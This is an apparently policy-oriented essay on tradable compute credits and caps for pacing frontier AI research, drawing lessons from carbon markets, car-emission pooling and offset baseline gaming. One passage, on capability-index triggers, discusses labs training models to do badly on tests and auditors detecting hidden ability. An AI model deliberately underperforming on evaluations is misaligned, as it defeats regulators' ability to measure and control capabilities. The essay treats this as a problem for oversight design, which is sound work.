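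Supporters of hourly matching expect it to raise the price of clean power at night and on still days, which would reward batteries and other plants that can supply it then. Opponents worry that the rule will be expensive to follow and that some companies will stop buying renewable power altogether. Neither condition directly requires a new plant. The 50-year-old dam generates at night, and a data centre on the same grid could buy its certificates under the new rules. The limit on a plant's age deals with this problem more directly than the other restrictions that Bjørn, Lund and Brander tested.

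Compute credits would raise the same questions about time and place. A lab could earn credits in January, when its researchers happened to need few chips, and sell them to a lab planning a huge training run in November. The annual totals would balance, but the run would still go ahead. Requiring buyers to use credits in the quarter when the seller earned them would limit such trades, but would also give labs less flexibility. An equivalent of the deliverability rule would require that the seller's chips could have done the buyer's work, so that credits from scattered old chips couldn't cover training on a single large cluster.

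The two methods of reporting emissions would be worth copying unchanged. If a lab published both its measured use and its use after credits, readers could see how much of its compliance it had bought. In the example of firms A and B, B would report that 50% of its compute served customers and that credits brought the figure to 70%. If B published only the second number, it would appear to have cut its research.

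### Car makers that merge their averages

EU Regulation 2019/631 limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars that each manufacturer registers in a year. A manufacturer that exceeds its limit pays €95 per car registered for every gram per kilometre over. Article 6 allows manufacturers to form a pool, and the Commission checks the pool's average as if its members were one company. The members agree privately on who pays whom.

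A manufacturer that registers 900,000 cars averaging 110 grams per kilometre against a limit of 94 would be fined 16 × €95 × 900,000, or about €1.37 billion. If it forms a pool with a company that registers 160,000 electric cars, the average across all 1.06 million cars is 93.4 grams and neither company pays a fine. (This assumes the same limit for both companies, though real limits vary with the weight of the cars.) The first manufacturer would save money by paying its partner any amount below €1.37 billion, or about €8,550 per electric car.

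In 2019, Fiat Chrysler formed a pool with Tesla, which makes only electric cars. Fiat Chrysler had been slow to develop its own, and it expected to spend about €1.8 billion on emissions credits in Europe and the United States over several years. In 2021, it merged with the French group PSA to form Stellantis, whose chief executive said that PSA's electric technology would let the company meet the European limits without Tesla. When the limits tightened in 2025, Stellantis rejoined Tesla in a pool that also included Toyota, Ford, Mazda and Subaru.

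The EU then relaxed the rule with a 2025 amendment that lets manufacturers meet their limits on average over 2025, 2026 and 2027 instead of in each year. A company with a limit of 94 grams could average 104 in the first year, 94 in the second and 84 in the third. If it registered a million cars a year, it would avoid a fine of €950 million for 2025. It would also have less need to pay Tesla that year, though it would have to catch up later.

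Averaging across years does less harm for carbon dioxide than it would for AI research. Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere over decades, so a tonne emitted in 2025 does nearly the same damage as one emitted in 2027. But if a lab used 25% of its compute for capabilities R&D this year and promised to use 5% in two years, it would have the more capable models early, and the later cut wouldn't take them away.

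Pools raise a further problem for AI labs because members need to know enough about each other to manage their joint average. To prevent a pool from becoming a cartel, the EU rule lets unconnected car makers share only data on their emissions, limits and registrations. Labs would need a similar rule, with an auditor as intermediary, because competitors could learn a great deal about each other's research from detailed logs of compute use.

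### American credits and a penalty of zero

American regulators have used credits instead of pools. A manufacturer that beats the federal fuel-economy standard earns credits and can sell them to one that misses it. Federal rules on greenhouse gases and Californian rules on electric cars have also created credits. Tesla earns them on cars it would sell anyway, so they cost it almost nothing. Its annual reports show credit revenue of $1.58 billion in 2020 and $2.76 billion in 2024, including income from European pools.

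In July 2025, Congress set the penalty for missing the fuel-economy standard to zero. The standard remained in law and manufacturers could still trade credits, but they no longer had a financial reason to buy them for compliance. Tesla's credit revenue fell from $739 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $417 million in the third quarter of 2025. Congress and federal agencies were also weakening other vehicle rules at the time, so the penalty change can't account for the whole fall. Tesla still earned credit revenue because it had existing contracts and buyers under other rules.

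A buyer won't pay more for a credit than the fine it avoids. If the fine for exceeding a compute cap were $2 per GPU-hour, no credit would sell for more than $2, and a lab that valued a GPU-hour of research at $10 would pay the fine. If a later government set the fine to zero, labs that had moved chips to customer work expecting to sell credits would lose that income, even though the cap was still law. Labs would have to consider this risk before moving any chips, so a penalty that looks temporary weakens the incentive from the start.

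### Whether credit income built electric cars

Tesla would have made a loss in 2020 without credits, because its profit of about $0.7 billion was less than half its credit revenue. That revenue may have paid for factories, reassured lenders or allowed lower prices. Each additional electric car also brings in a credit, which makes expansion more profitable.

But Tesla raised about $12 billion by selling shares in the same year, far more than it earned from credits. It could probably have kept building factories with less credit income, though investors might have paid less for its shares if it had been losing money. It's hard to say how many extra cars the credit payments led Tesla to build, because there is no otherwise identical company without credits to compare it with.

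Within a pool, each extra electric car allows another member to sell more petrol cars, as long as the pool's average stays below the limit. Credit income could therefore help an electric car maker grow without reducing the total emissions allowed that year. The reduction would come later, if cheaper and better electric cars made it easier for governments to tighten the limits.

Buyers also had a strong reason to change. A manufacturer that pays thousands of euros to count each of a competitor's electric cars toward its own compliance would save that money by selling its own electric cars, and would stop funding the competitor. Stellantis's exit from the Tesla pool in 2021 fits this explanation, but the evidence is ambiguous because the company acquired the technology through a merger that had many other motives, and because it was buying again four years later.

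### When payment changed later behaviour

Car makers had the strongest incentive to change because the payments were large compared with the cost of the product. In the example above, a seller receiving up to €8,550 a car could cut its prices substantially or earn much more from each sale. Certificates at $2 added less than 6% to the example wind farm's income. In statistical transfers, the €15 per MWh goes to a government, and a wind farm's owner receives it only if the government passes it on.

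Even for cars, the evidence that payments changed behaviour is suggestive at best. The Danish hydrogen tender is better documented. Denmark held it because it had agreed to do so in return for the Dutch money, and the price hardly mattered. Power purchase agreements can similarly commit a buyer's money to a particular plant before anyone builds it. The weakest cases are the Baltic surpluses and the old dams, where the seller had already done the work and could earn the same money without changing anything.

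A lab selling compute credits would be more like Tesla than Lithuania, because the lab would both receive the money and decide how to use the chips. But it would move more chips to customer work only if the credits sold for more than the move would cost. At a few cents a credit, it would probably sell only the surplus it already had.

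## Setting the target and tightening it

A credit will sell for more than a few cents only if the target forces some labs to change how they use their compute. Keeping a target that tight is hard because labs add chips quickly and get more out of each chip every year. A target that binds in January could be loose by December unless the regulator decides in advance how to adjust it.

### A share cap in a growing lab

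The imaginary lab in Larsen and Dean's proposal spends 64% of its compute directly on capabilities R&D. A 15% cap would divide that by about 4.3. But the cap is a share of whatever compute the lab has, so the permitted R&D grows as fast as the lab does. If total compute multiplies by g each year, R&D returns to its old level after:

years = ln(64 / 15) / ln(g)

If compute grows 2.5 times a year, that takes about 1.6 years, but recent growth has been faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. These estimates are more tentative than Epoch AI's usual data, but they imply roughly fourfold growth a year. At that rate, R&D compute returns to its starting level in just over a year.

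The table follows a lab that begins with 100 million GPU-hours and quadruples its compute every year. All quantities are in millions of GPU-hours.

| Year | Total compute | R&D without a cap (64%) | R&D under a 15% cap | Share that would hold R&D at 15 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 64 | 15 | 15% |
| Second | 400 | 256 | 60 | 3.75% |
| Third | 1,600 | 1,024 | 240 | 0.94% |

The cap still matters in the third year, when the lab does 240 million hours of R&D instead of 1,024 million. But it puts the lab's research compute only about a year behind where it would have been, and the gap never widens. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly argues that each step up in capabilities takes multiplicatively more compute, so labs that gave up a large share of theirs would fall behind by less than one might expect. This is more reassuring for an American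 government worried about its lead over China than for one that wants a long delay.

Growth in the labs' compute may slow. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to quadruple their compute again in 2026, but the world's stock of AI chips only tripled in 2025, and the two labs can grow faster than that stock only until they have most of it. If their compute tripled each year, R&D compute under a 15% cap would return to its old level in 1.3 years.

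An absolute limit of 15 million GPU-hours avoids this problem. A regulator could get the same result with a falling share, as in the last column, but it would have to forecast each lab's growth. If the lab tripled its compute instead of quadrupling it, a share of 3.75% would allow only 11.25 million hours.

The case for shares is mostly practical. A regulator can announce a 15% cap before it knows how many chips anyone has. A new lab automatically gets room for research, whereas under a fixed total it would have to buy allowances, possibly from rivals. The regulator would also have to divide a fixed total among the labs, and dividing it by past use would give every lab a reason to use more now. These are good reasons to start with a share but weaker reasons to keep one, because if compute grows fourfold a year, a 15% cap will permit 16 times as much research after two years.

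### The same compute does more each year

Even a fixed cap on GPU-hours loosens over time as researchers find better methods. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a given amount of compute can do what about 2.8 times as much could do a year earlier, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the gain was about fourfold a year.

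At the central estimate, 15 million GPU-hours would do the work of 64 million after 17 months, with a range of 10 to 29 months. Under a 15% share cap, the two kinds of growth multiply to more than 11-fold a year, and the lab would return to its original effective R&D in about seven months.

That arithmetic assumes that gains in training efficiency apply equally to everything a lab counts as R&D, which is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found that most of the measured gains came from changes that help more as compute grows, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Small models improved far more slowly. A lab whose training runs had stopped growing might therefore gain less than 2.8-fold a year. But the estimate by Ho and colleagues covers only pre-training, and labs have since found large gains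 in later stages of training.

The cap itself may also slow the search for better methods, since labs find them by running experiments. Epoch AI reports that final training runs made up a small share of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Suppose the final run takes 10 million of the lab's 64 million hours. The lab could still do that run under a cap of 15 million hours, but the compute left for everything else, including experiments, would fall from 54 million hours to 5 million.

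Nobody knows how much the cap would slow algorithmic progress. If the speed of progress followed the square root of research compute (a relationship invented for illustration), dividing compute by 4.3 would roughly halve the speed. Algorithmic progress would then take nearly three years, instead of 17 months, to loosen a fixed limit back to its starting point. If progress depended mainly on good researchers thinking hard, the cap would slow it much less.

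Lifland argues that pacing works far better when it slows this progress too. If a government only delays training runs, better methods pile up unused, in what he calls a "software overhang". Labs could apply them all at once when the government approved a run, and China could steal them in the meantime. This is a good reason to limit all capabilities R&D, including experiments, even though Christoph's proposal to issue permits for large training runs would be simpler.

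A regulator could also build algorithmic progress into the limit. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a forum post from 2023, suggested a ceiling on the size of any training run, starting at 10^24 FLOP in 2022 and rising 58% a year. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.) If a new method halved the compute needed for a given result, each FLOP spent using that method would count double. Applied to a cap on R&D, the rule would be:

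next year's limit = this year's limit × h / a

Here h is the growth in effective compute the regulator wants to allow, and a is the measured efficiency gain. If h is 1.58 and a is 2.8, the limit in actual FLOP would have to fall by 44% a year. A government might find that hard to explain to labs that had just bought four times as many chips.

The post fixed its starting point at 1 January 2022, before the debate began, so that nobody could win a higher ceiling by dragging out negotiations. One commenter objected that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, which the ceiling wouldn't reach until 2029, so every other lab would have been agreeing to stay behind. A compute cap involves the same choice of starting date. A past date removes the reason to expand research before the law takes effect, but a current one would be easier for the labs to accept.

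### How a floor on inference can reward expansion

A floor on external inference limits a ratio, as does a low-carbon fuel standard, which limits the average carbon emitted per unit of energy that a fuel supplier sells. Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009), in *Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?*, showed that such a standard can raise the total emissions it is meant to lower.

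A supplier can reduce its average emissions per unit by selling less high-carbon fuel or more low-carbon fuel. Suppose it sells 80 units of petrol, each emitting 100 kilograms, and 20 units of ethanol, each emitting 80. The average is 96 kilograms per unit and the total is 9,600 kilograms. If the standard is 90, the supplier can comply by selling 60 units of each. Its total emissions then rise to 10,800 kilograms, because it cut petrol by 20 units but added 40 units of ethanol.

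The standard in effect taxes fuel dirtier than the limit and subsidises cleaner fuel, even though the cleaner fuel also emits carbon. Holland and colleagues simulated a national standard for petrol and ethanol and found that emissions fell under a broad range of assumptions. The average cost was $307 to $2,272 per tonne avoided, compared with $60 to $868 under a cost-effective policy. A standard could therefore raise emissions, but unnecessary cost is the more likely problem.

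The same tax and subsidy appear under a 70% floor on inference. If a lab uses I hours for customers and R hours for everything else, its surplus or shortfall is:

I − 0.7 × (I + R) = 0.3 × I − 0.7 × R

Each hour of inference for customers therefore earns 0.3 credits, and each hour of other work requires 0.7. At $2 a credit, a lab gains 60 cents for every hour of inference it adds and pays $1.40 for every hour of R&D. A lab with 36 million hours of inference and 64 million of R&D could comply by moving 34 million hours from R&D to inference, or by keeping its R&D unchanged and adding 113 million hours of inference. If its compute grew fourfold a year, it would have enough chips for the second option in six or seven months.

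Burning ethanol always emits carbon, but answering a customer's question may add nothing to capabilities, so the parallel with fuel is inexact. If inference adds nothing, the floor can only discourage R&D. But suppose an hour of inference advances capabilities a tenth as much as an hour of R&D, through customer data and the engineering needed to run models at scale. A lab that went from 36 million hours of inference and 64 million of R&D to 140 million and 60 million would meet the floor exactly. Its R&D would fall, but its total contribution to capabilities would rise from the equivalent of 67.6 million hours of R&D to 74 million.

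The extra chips would also be a problem after the rule ended. AI Futures Project warns that a long international agreement could build up "dry tinder", meaning compute that labs aren't using for capabilities, which could make progress extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. It considers this less important for a short domestic scheme. Still, a floor with tradable credits would pay labs to add more of this compute, while a cap in GPU-hours would not.

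### Over-allocation and repair in the EU carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System is the longest test of what happens when a regulator issues too many allowances. Since 2005 it has required power stations and heavy industry to surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. In the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, governments relied heavily on companies' own forecasts and gave nearly all the allowances away. The first audited figures, published in spring 2006, showed that companies had more allowances than emissions. The price fell from about €30 to less than €15 within weeks. Companies couldn't carry allowances into the next phase, so the allowances were worth almost nothing by the end of 2007.

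Governments had issued too many allowances, but some of the surplus came from real cuts in emissions. In *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, Ellerman and Buchner (2008) estimated that companies had cut emissions by 50 to 100 million tonnes a year in 2005 and 2006, out of a total of about 2 billion. In its first year, a compute regulator would likewise see that labs had credits left over but be unable to tell how many labs had moved chips to earn them.

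The second phase began with a tighter cap, and then the financial crisis shut factories and cut demand for power. Companies also used more than a billion cheap credits from projects outside the EU. By 2013 they held about 2 billion spare allowances, roughly a year's worth of emissions. The European Commission proposed to delay some auctions, and when the European Parliament voted against this in April 2013, the price dropped below €3. Parliament later agreed to hold back 900 million allowances.

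A similar surplus could build up in compute without a recession. Suppose a regulator expects a lab to have 400 million GPU-hours next year and issues it 60 million allowances to cover 15% of them. If delays in connecting data centres to the grid leave the lab with only 250 million hours, the same allowances cover 24%.

The EU's lasting fix was the Market Stability Reserve, which adjusts supply by formula. Each year since 2019, officials have counted the spare allowances in circulation. Under the original thresholds, if there were more than 833 million, the reserve withheld allowances equal to 24% of that total from the following year's auctions. If there were fewer than 400 million, it released 100 million. At the start of 2023, about 2.5 billion allowances in the reserve became permanently invalid.

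The EU also made the cap fall faster. From 2013 it fell each year by 1.74% of its average level in the second phase. The EU raised this rate to 2.2% from 2021, 4.3% from 2024 and 4.4% from 2028. Because traders expected scarcity, the price rose from about €8 at the start of 2018 to about €25 by the end of that year, before the reserve had taken in any allowances. It briefly passed €100 in February 2023.

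Researchers dispute how much of the roughly 47% fall in covered emissions came from the scheme. Renewable energy subsidies, cheap gas, the recession and coal closures all contributed, so they compare covered companies or sectors with similar ones outside the scheme. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System Reduced CO2 Emissions Despite Low Prices*, estimated that the scheme cut emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes from 2008 to 2016, or 3.8% compared with having no carbon market. Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, found that regulated French manufacturers cut their emissions by 14–16% with no detectable loss of output. Both studies cover years when allowances were mostly cheap, so they may understate the effect of later, higher prices.

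The scheme had an effect even when it was loose, though a much smaller one than the headline fall. One explanation for its effect at €5 is that companies expected the price to rise and invested early. Labs would likewise need to believe that the target was going to tighten, and they would have less time to act on that belief. Ten years passed between the recession and the start of the reserve, whereas a lab growing fourfold a year would outgrow a 15% cap within a year.

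Under a fixed cap, allowances that one participant doesn't use can also go to others. When a government closes a coal plant, the owner no longer needs allowances for it, and other companies can use them to emit more. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed makes another part rise. The reserve weakens this effect by absorbing and cancelling part of any surplus.

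Anthropic showed this sort of restraint in November 2026, when it postponed the pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen safeguards, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). If a tradable cap had been in force, the delay might have left Anthropic with unused allowances. Selling them would have let a competitor do the work Anthropic had put off. To prevent that, Anthropic would have had to retire the allowances, or the regulator would have needed a reserve to absorb them.

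### Saved credits and borrowed ones

Banking means keeping unused credits for a later year. It would have prevented the EU's carbon price from falling to zero in 2007, since companies would have kept allowances they could use in 2008. It also gives a lab a reason to keep reducing its R&D after it has met this year's target. Companies with saved credits want the scheme to survive, because a repeal would make their savings worthless.

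When the goal is to pace AI, the danger is that a lab will save up compute and use it in a burst. A lab capped at an average of 15 million GPU-hours a year could use 10 million a year for three years and 30 million in the fourth. Such timing would matter little for carbon dioxide, but if algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, a GPU-hour in the fourth year does about 22 times as much as one in the first. The lab would therefore get much more research out of the same total hours than if it had used 15 million every year.

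All the labs might also use their saved credits at once. If AI systems became able to do most research themselves, compute for R&D would suddenly be worth far more, and every lab would have a reason to use its credits right away. AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown is most valuable at this stage.

One remedy is to reduce the value of saved credits each year. If a credit lost 65% of its value annually, it would cover about the same amount of effective research whenever the lab used it. The 15 million credits saved over three years would then cover only 2.6 million extra hours in the fourth. The regulator could also make credits expire after a year, or limit the share of a lab's R&D that savings can cover, for example to a tenth. Strict limits bring back some of the 2007 problem, because credits near expiry become nearly worthless whenever there are too many of them.

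Borrowing lets a company exceed its target now and make up for it later. The EU's carbon market long allowed a mild form, because companies received the next year's free allowances before they had to surrender those for the year just ended. Borrowing compute credits would give a lab more capable models sooner, but repaying them would slow it later, when the danger is greater. A regulator might accept that exchange if it could be sure of repayment. However, a lab deep in debt would have a strong reason to lobby for forgiveness, and if it went bankrupt or the law changed, nothing would undo the research. Charging interest helps only with labs that expect to repay. A better rule would allow borrowing for a few weeks to cover accounting errors and ban it over longer periods.

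### Price floors, price ceilings and fees

Some carbon markets limit the price directly. California has set a minimum price at its auctions since 2012, starting at $10 a tonne and rising each year by 5% plus inflation. If nobody bids the minimum, the state keeps the allowances. Britain added a tax on power stations' fossil fuels in 2013, on top of the low EU price. Coal's share of British electricity fell from about 40% in 2012 to about 5% in 2018, though air pollution rules and new wind farms also helped.

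A price floor would be useful in a young compute market because it would give labs a financial reason to move chips out of low-value research even if the regulator had overestimated their needs. If credits cost at least $3 per GPU-hour, a lab that valued its least useful research at $2 per GPU-hour would give up that research and save $1 per GPU-hour. The floor requires an auction or a regulator willing to buy credits back, because nothing stops the price from falling below it if labs receive all their allowances free and only trade among themselves.

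A price ceiling protects labs from unexpected costs. The regulator promises to sell as many extra allowances as anyone wants at, say, $10. But if a breakthrough makes research worth $50 an hour, labs will buy allowances until they run out of chips, and the cap will no longer limit compute use. As a compromise, the regulator could sell only a fixed reserve of extra allowances at the ceiling price. Labs could then exceed the cap by perhaps 5% in total, and once the reserve sold out, the price could rise above the ceiling.

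An unlimited supply of credits at the ceiling price turns the cap into a fee on research compute, so a simple fee might be better from the start. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman 1974) gives the standard test for choosing between them. If the regulator knew what it would cost labs to cut research, a fee and a cap could produce the same result. Because it doesn't know, it has to choose which mistake to risk. A fee fixes the cost of each compute hour but leaves the amount of research uncertain, while a cap does the reverse.

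The answer depends on how fast costs and benefits change as labs cut more. Let c be the slope of marginal cost, meaning how much dearer each further unit of cuts becomes. Let b be the slope of marginal benefit, meaning how much less good each further unit does. Let σ² be the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost. The expected advantage of a fee over a cap is:

σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

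The fee is better when c is larger than b, and the cap is better when b is larger. In an example where σ is 1 and c is 0.1, with cuts measured in millions of GPU-hours and money in millions of dollars, the fee is better by $4 million if b is 0.02, and the cap is better by $10 million if b is 0.3. A typical error in this example would change the amount of research under a fee by 10 million GPU-hours. That is tolerable if each extra hour does about the same harm, but very bad if harm rises sharply past a nearby threshold.

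Many economists favour a tax on carbon dioxide on these grounds. The harm from an extra tonne hardly depends on how much the world emits that year, so b is small. The same reasoning might favour a fee on AI research while AI is far from any dangerous threshold. But a little extra research might matter enormously when AI is close to being able to improve itself without human help. A cap would then be safer, even if it cost labs far more than expected.

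Weitzman's basic formula assumes that errors about cost are unrelated to errors about benefit. Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, showed that the case for a quantity limit is stronger if cost and benefit tend to be higher than expected at the same time. That seems likely here, because a discovery that made research compute more productive would make labs willing to pay more for compute and also make their research more dangerous. Under a fee, research would increase just when the regulator most wanted it to fall. The formula also assumes that the regulator can't revise its choice, so frequent adjustments would narrow the gap between a fee and a quantity limit.

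### What would trigger an adjustment

Lifland distinguishes unconditional pacing, such as a 10% cap on AI R&D throughout the period of rapid progress, from conditional pacing, which depends on evidence about risk or capability. A schedule of falling caps is unconditional. Labs can plan around it, but it stays the same whether algorithms improve 1.8-fold or 5.3-fold a year. Epoch AI recommends periodic reviews because compute has become a less reliable proxy for what models can do.

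AI Futures Project would adjust its floors using a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single number. The measure would include private tests and perhaps give extra weight to risky abilities, especially automating AI research. A lab could respond by training its models to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably catch this by training a model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appeared, and by having AI systems search the lab's research records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

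OpenAI favours pretraining loss, a measure taken earlier in training. Also expressed as perplexity, it measures how well a model predicts text before a lab trains it for particular jobs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues more broadly for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

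Loss is hard to fake by training a model to fail tests, but Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that it doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning, such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A lab could therefore keep its loss steady while its models became much better at AI research. Pachocki also acknowledges that labs calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News. That makes perplexity a poor basis for a common cap until labs agree on a method.

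A more basic disagreement is over whether to limit compute at all. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes pacing one of five principles for American legislation. UA.News reports that he considers two versions, a limit on the compute that labs devote to capabilities and a ban on training or deploying models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards. He prefers the second. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he suggests no values for the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency.

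Capability thresholds automatically account for better algorithms, and they let a lab do any amount of research below the threshold. But they would leave nothing to trade in a credit market. A lab whose model is well below a threshold has no surplus hours to sell, and letting it sell permission to build a dangerous model would defeat the purpose. Auditors also could test a model only after the lab had trained it, as with Christoph's risk multipliers.

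The two could work together if measured capability determined how many allowances the regulator issued next. Suppose, for illustration, that the regulator issues 100 million allowances a quarter and aims for a capability index to rise by no more than 3 points a quarter. If the index rises by 5, it issues only 80 million the next quarter. It raises the number again only after auditors confirm that labs have reached a milestone in monitoring their models. Quarterly changes would be frequent by the standards of carbon markets, but a lab whose compute grows fourfold a year adds 41% in a single quarter.

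This rule would penalize every lab for the fastest lab's progress. The leader would keep all the benefit of a 5-point jump but bear only part of the cut, so it would have little reason to hold back. The regulator could instead take the whole 20 million from the labs whose models had advanced most. That would be fairer, but it would give those labs the strongest reason to hide what their models could do.

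## Baselines and credit for what would have happened anyway

A regulator that has set a target also needs a baseline, the level of use below which a lab earns credits. If the baseline is higher than what the lab would have used anyway, the lab can sell credits without changing anything.

The choice of baseline matters most when the seller has no target of its own to limit the total. Most of the evidence on baselines comes from carbon offset schemes, where sellers have no such target.

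### Four baselines for one lab

Suppose a lab used 60 million GPU-hours for capabilities R&D last year. This year it has 150 million GPU-hours in total and uses 55 million of them for capabilities R&D. The number of credits it earns depends on how the regulator sets the baseline.

| Method | Calculation | Baseline | Credits earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past use | Last year's R&D | 60 | 5 |
| Forecast use | The lab's plan for this year | 90 | 35 |
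| Industry benchmark | 30% of the lab's 150 units | 45 | 0 |
| Negotiation | Halfway between past use and the plan | 75 | 20 |

A baseline set from past use is the easiest to audit, but it favours labs that have done a lot of R&D. A lab that switched half its research chips to serving customers two years ago has a low baseline and little left to cut. Such baselines also go out of date quickly when labs are growing fast.

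A baseline set by forecast allows for growth, but the lab knows its own plans best and earns more credits if it exaggerates them. EU governments relied on company forecasts for their first carbon allocations and issued too many allowances.

With a benchmark, the regulator compares the lab with the rest of the industry, so the lab can't do much to raise its own baseline. But similar labs are hard to find. A company with a popular chatbot will easily put less than 30% of its compute into R&D, while a startup with no product yet may put in nearly all of it.

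Negotiation lets the regulator consider such differences. It also rewards whichever labs have the best lawyers, and outsiders can't easily check the result.

### Why nobody can observe the comparison case

A credited cut is additional if it would not have happened without the income from selling credits. To test this, an auditor would need to know how much compute the lab would have used that year without the scheme. Logs can't provide that figure because they record only actual use, such as 55 units for R&D.

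Researchers sometimes estimate what would have happened anyway by comparing groups. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in India that randomly gave 96 of 187 households a fuel-efficient stove. The project had approval to earn carbon credits for the wood its stoves would save. But the households with new stoves burned about as much wood as the others, and 40% of them kept using their old stoves as well.

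Such a trial needs many similar participants, and there are only a few frontier labs. Without random assignment, researchers have to build a comparison group, and the result depends on how they build it. Two research teams evaluated the same 26 projects meant to prevent deforestation. One concluded that 10.5% of the credits represented real reductions and the other 18.5%, and their estimates for individual projects agreed only moderately.

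Fast growth makes the problem worse for compute. Suppose an auditor expects a lab's R&D compute to grow from 60 units to 240 in a year. If that forecast overshoots by 24 units, or 10%, the auditor could not detect a real cut of 10 units.

### A shortage, an incident and a rush of customers

Suppose a lab has a baseline of 60 units of compute and uses 45 for R&D, so it appears to have earned 15 credits. Whether it should get them depends on why its R&D compute use fell.

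In the first case, a supplier delivers chips late. The lab planned to put 60 of its 100 units of compute into R&D, but it has only 75 units, and 60% of that is 45. It could sell 15 credits without having given anything up for the scheme, and a lab that did get its chips could buy the credits and do the research instead. The regulator can deal with this by adjusting the baseline to the number of chips installed, which lowers it from 60 to 45 and leaves no credits to sell.

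In the second case, a model behaves dangerously in testing and the lab halts some of its training. This cut isn't additional either, since the lab would have made it anyway for safety reasons. If the lab received credits for it, a competitor could buy them and do the work instead, as with Anthropic's delayed training run. Refusing credits may seem harsh on a lab that is losing money by being careful, but a government that wants to reward such pauses can pay the lab directly, without adjusting the baseline.

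Strong customer demand is the hardest case. If an hour of chip time is worth $10 to the lab's researchers and customers will pay $12 for it, the lab will serve customers with or without credits. If customers will pay only $9.50, a $1 credit could lead the lab to serve them instead of its researchers. The 15 units probably include some hours of each kind, and only the lab knows how many. A regulator could lower every lab's baseline when demand rises across the industry, but it would still miss a surge at just one lab.

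In an allowance market, the regulator doesn't have to work out what a company would have done anyway. A company can sell leftover allowances no matter why it has them, and the regulator has to deal with the surplus by tightening the total. This avoids a lot of argument over motives, but it works only if every seller is under the cap.

### How a lab can raise its own baseline

If a lab knows its baseline will depend on this year's compute use, it has a reason to do more R&D this year. Suppose one lab normally uses 60 units for R&D. It raises this to 70 in the baseline year, returns to 60 when the scheme begins, and sells 10 credits. A second lab also wants to use 60 units but has a limit of 50, so it buys the credits and uses 60.

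| | R&D in baseline year, both labs | R&D in first year of scheme, both labs | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Limit of 50 on the buyer, no trading | 120 | 110 | 230 |
| Credits from the inflated baseline | 130 | 120 | 250 |

The scheme has led to 10 more units of research than if the government had done nothing. In later years the total stays at 120, the same as with no scheme, for as long as the seller keeps its baseline of 70.

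Inflating the baseline can be very profitable. If a seller loses $1 million in customer revenue for each unit of compute it moves to research, moving 10 units to inflate its baseline costs $10 million once. At $2 million a credit, the seller then earns $20 million every year and also keeps the results of the extra research.

The lab might also get the same 10 credits to sell without moving any chips or doing any extra research in the baseline year, if it classified 10 units of borderline work as capabilities R&D that year and as something else afterwards. A regulator should therefore apply the same classification rules to the baseline year as to later years, and have the same auditors check both.

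### When waste was worth more than the product

The best-documented case of baseline gaming comes from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Industrialised countries could count credits from projects in developing countries towards their emissions targets. The developing countries had no targets, so each credit depended on an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project.

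Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 were the largest early source of credits. They also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, which the scheme counted as 11,700 times as harmful as carbon dioxide. They could earn credits by burning the waste gas instead of releasing it.

If making a kilogram of refrigerant produced 30 grams of waste, burning that waste cost the factory about 9 cents and earned it 0.35 credits, worth about €3.50 at €10 a credit. The refrigerant sold for about €1.60, so the factory could earn more than twice as much from destroying its waste as from selling its product. By May 2011, 19 of these projects had received 288 million credits, about half of all the CDM had issued, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011), a campaign group then known as CDM Watch.

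UN officials saw the danger and limited the credits. A factory couldn't earn credits on more refrigerant than it had made in its best baseline year. It also couldn't earn them on waste above 3% of output, or above its lowest past ratio of waste to output if that was less than 3%. New factories couldn't join the program.

The scheme was announced in 2003, and the baselines used data up to 2004. Factories in the scheme raised their output by about 50% over the baseline years, compared with the 33% analysts had predicted. They may have done so because they expected credits, or just because they had more customers.

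The evidence from later years is stronger, because at times some factories had already earned all the credits they were allowed for the year. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) used data from the registered projects to compare these periods with those when the factories could still earn credits. The factories produced significantly less waste gas when they could not earn credits for it.

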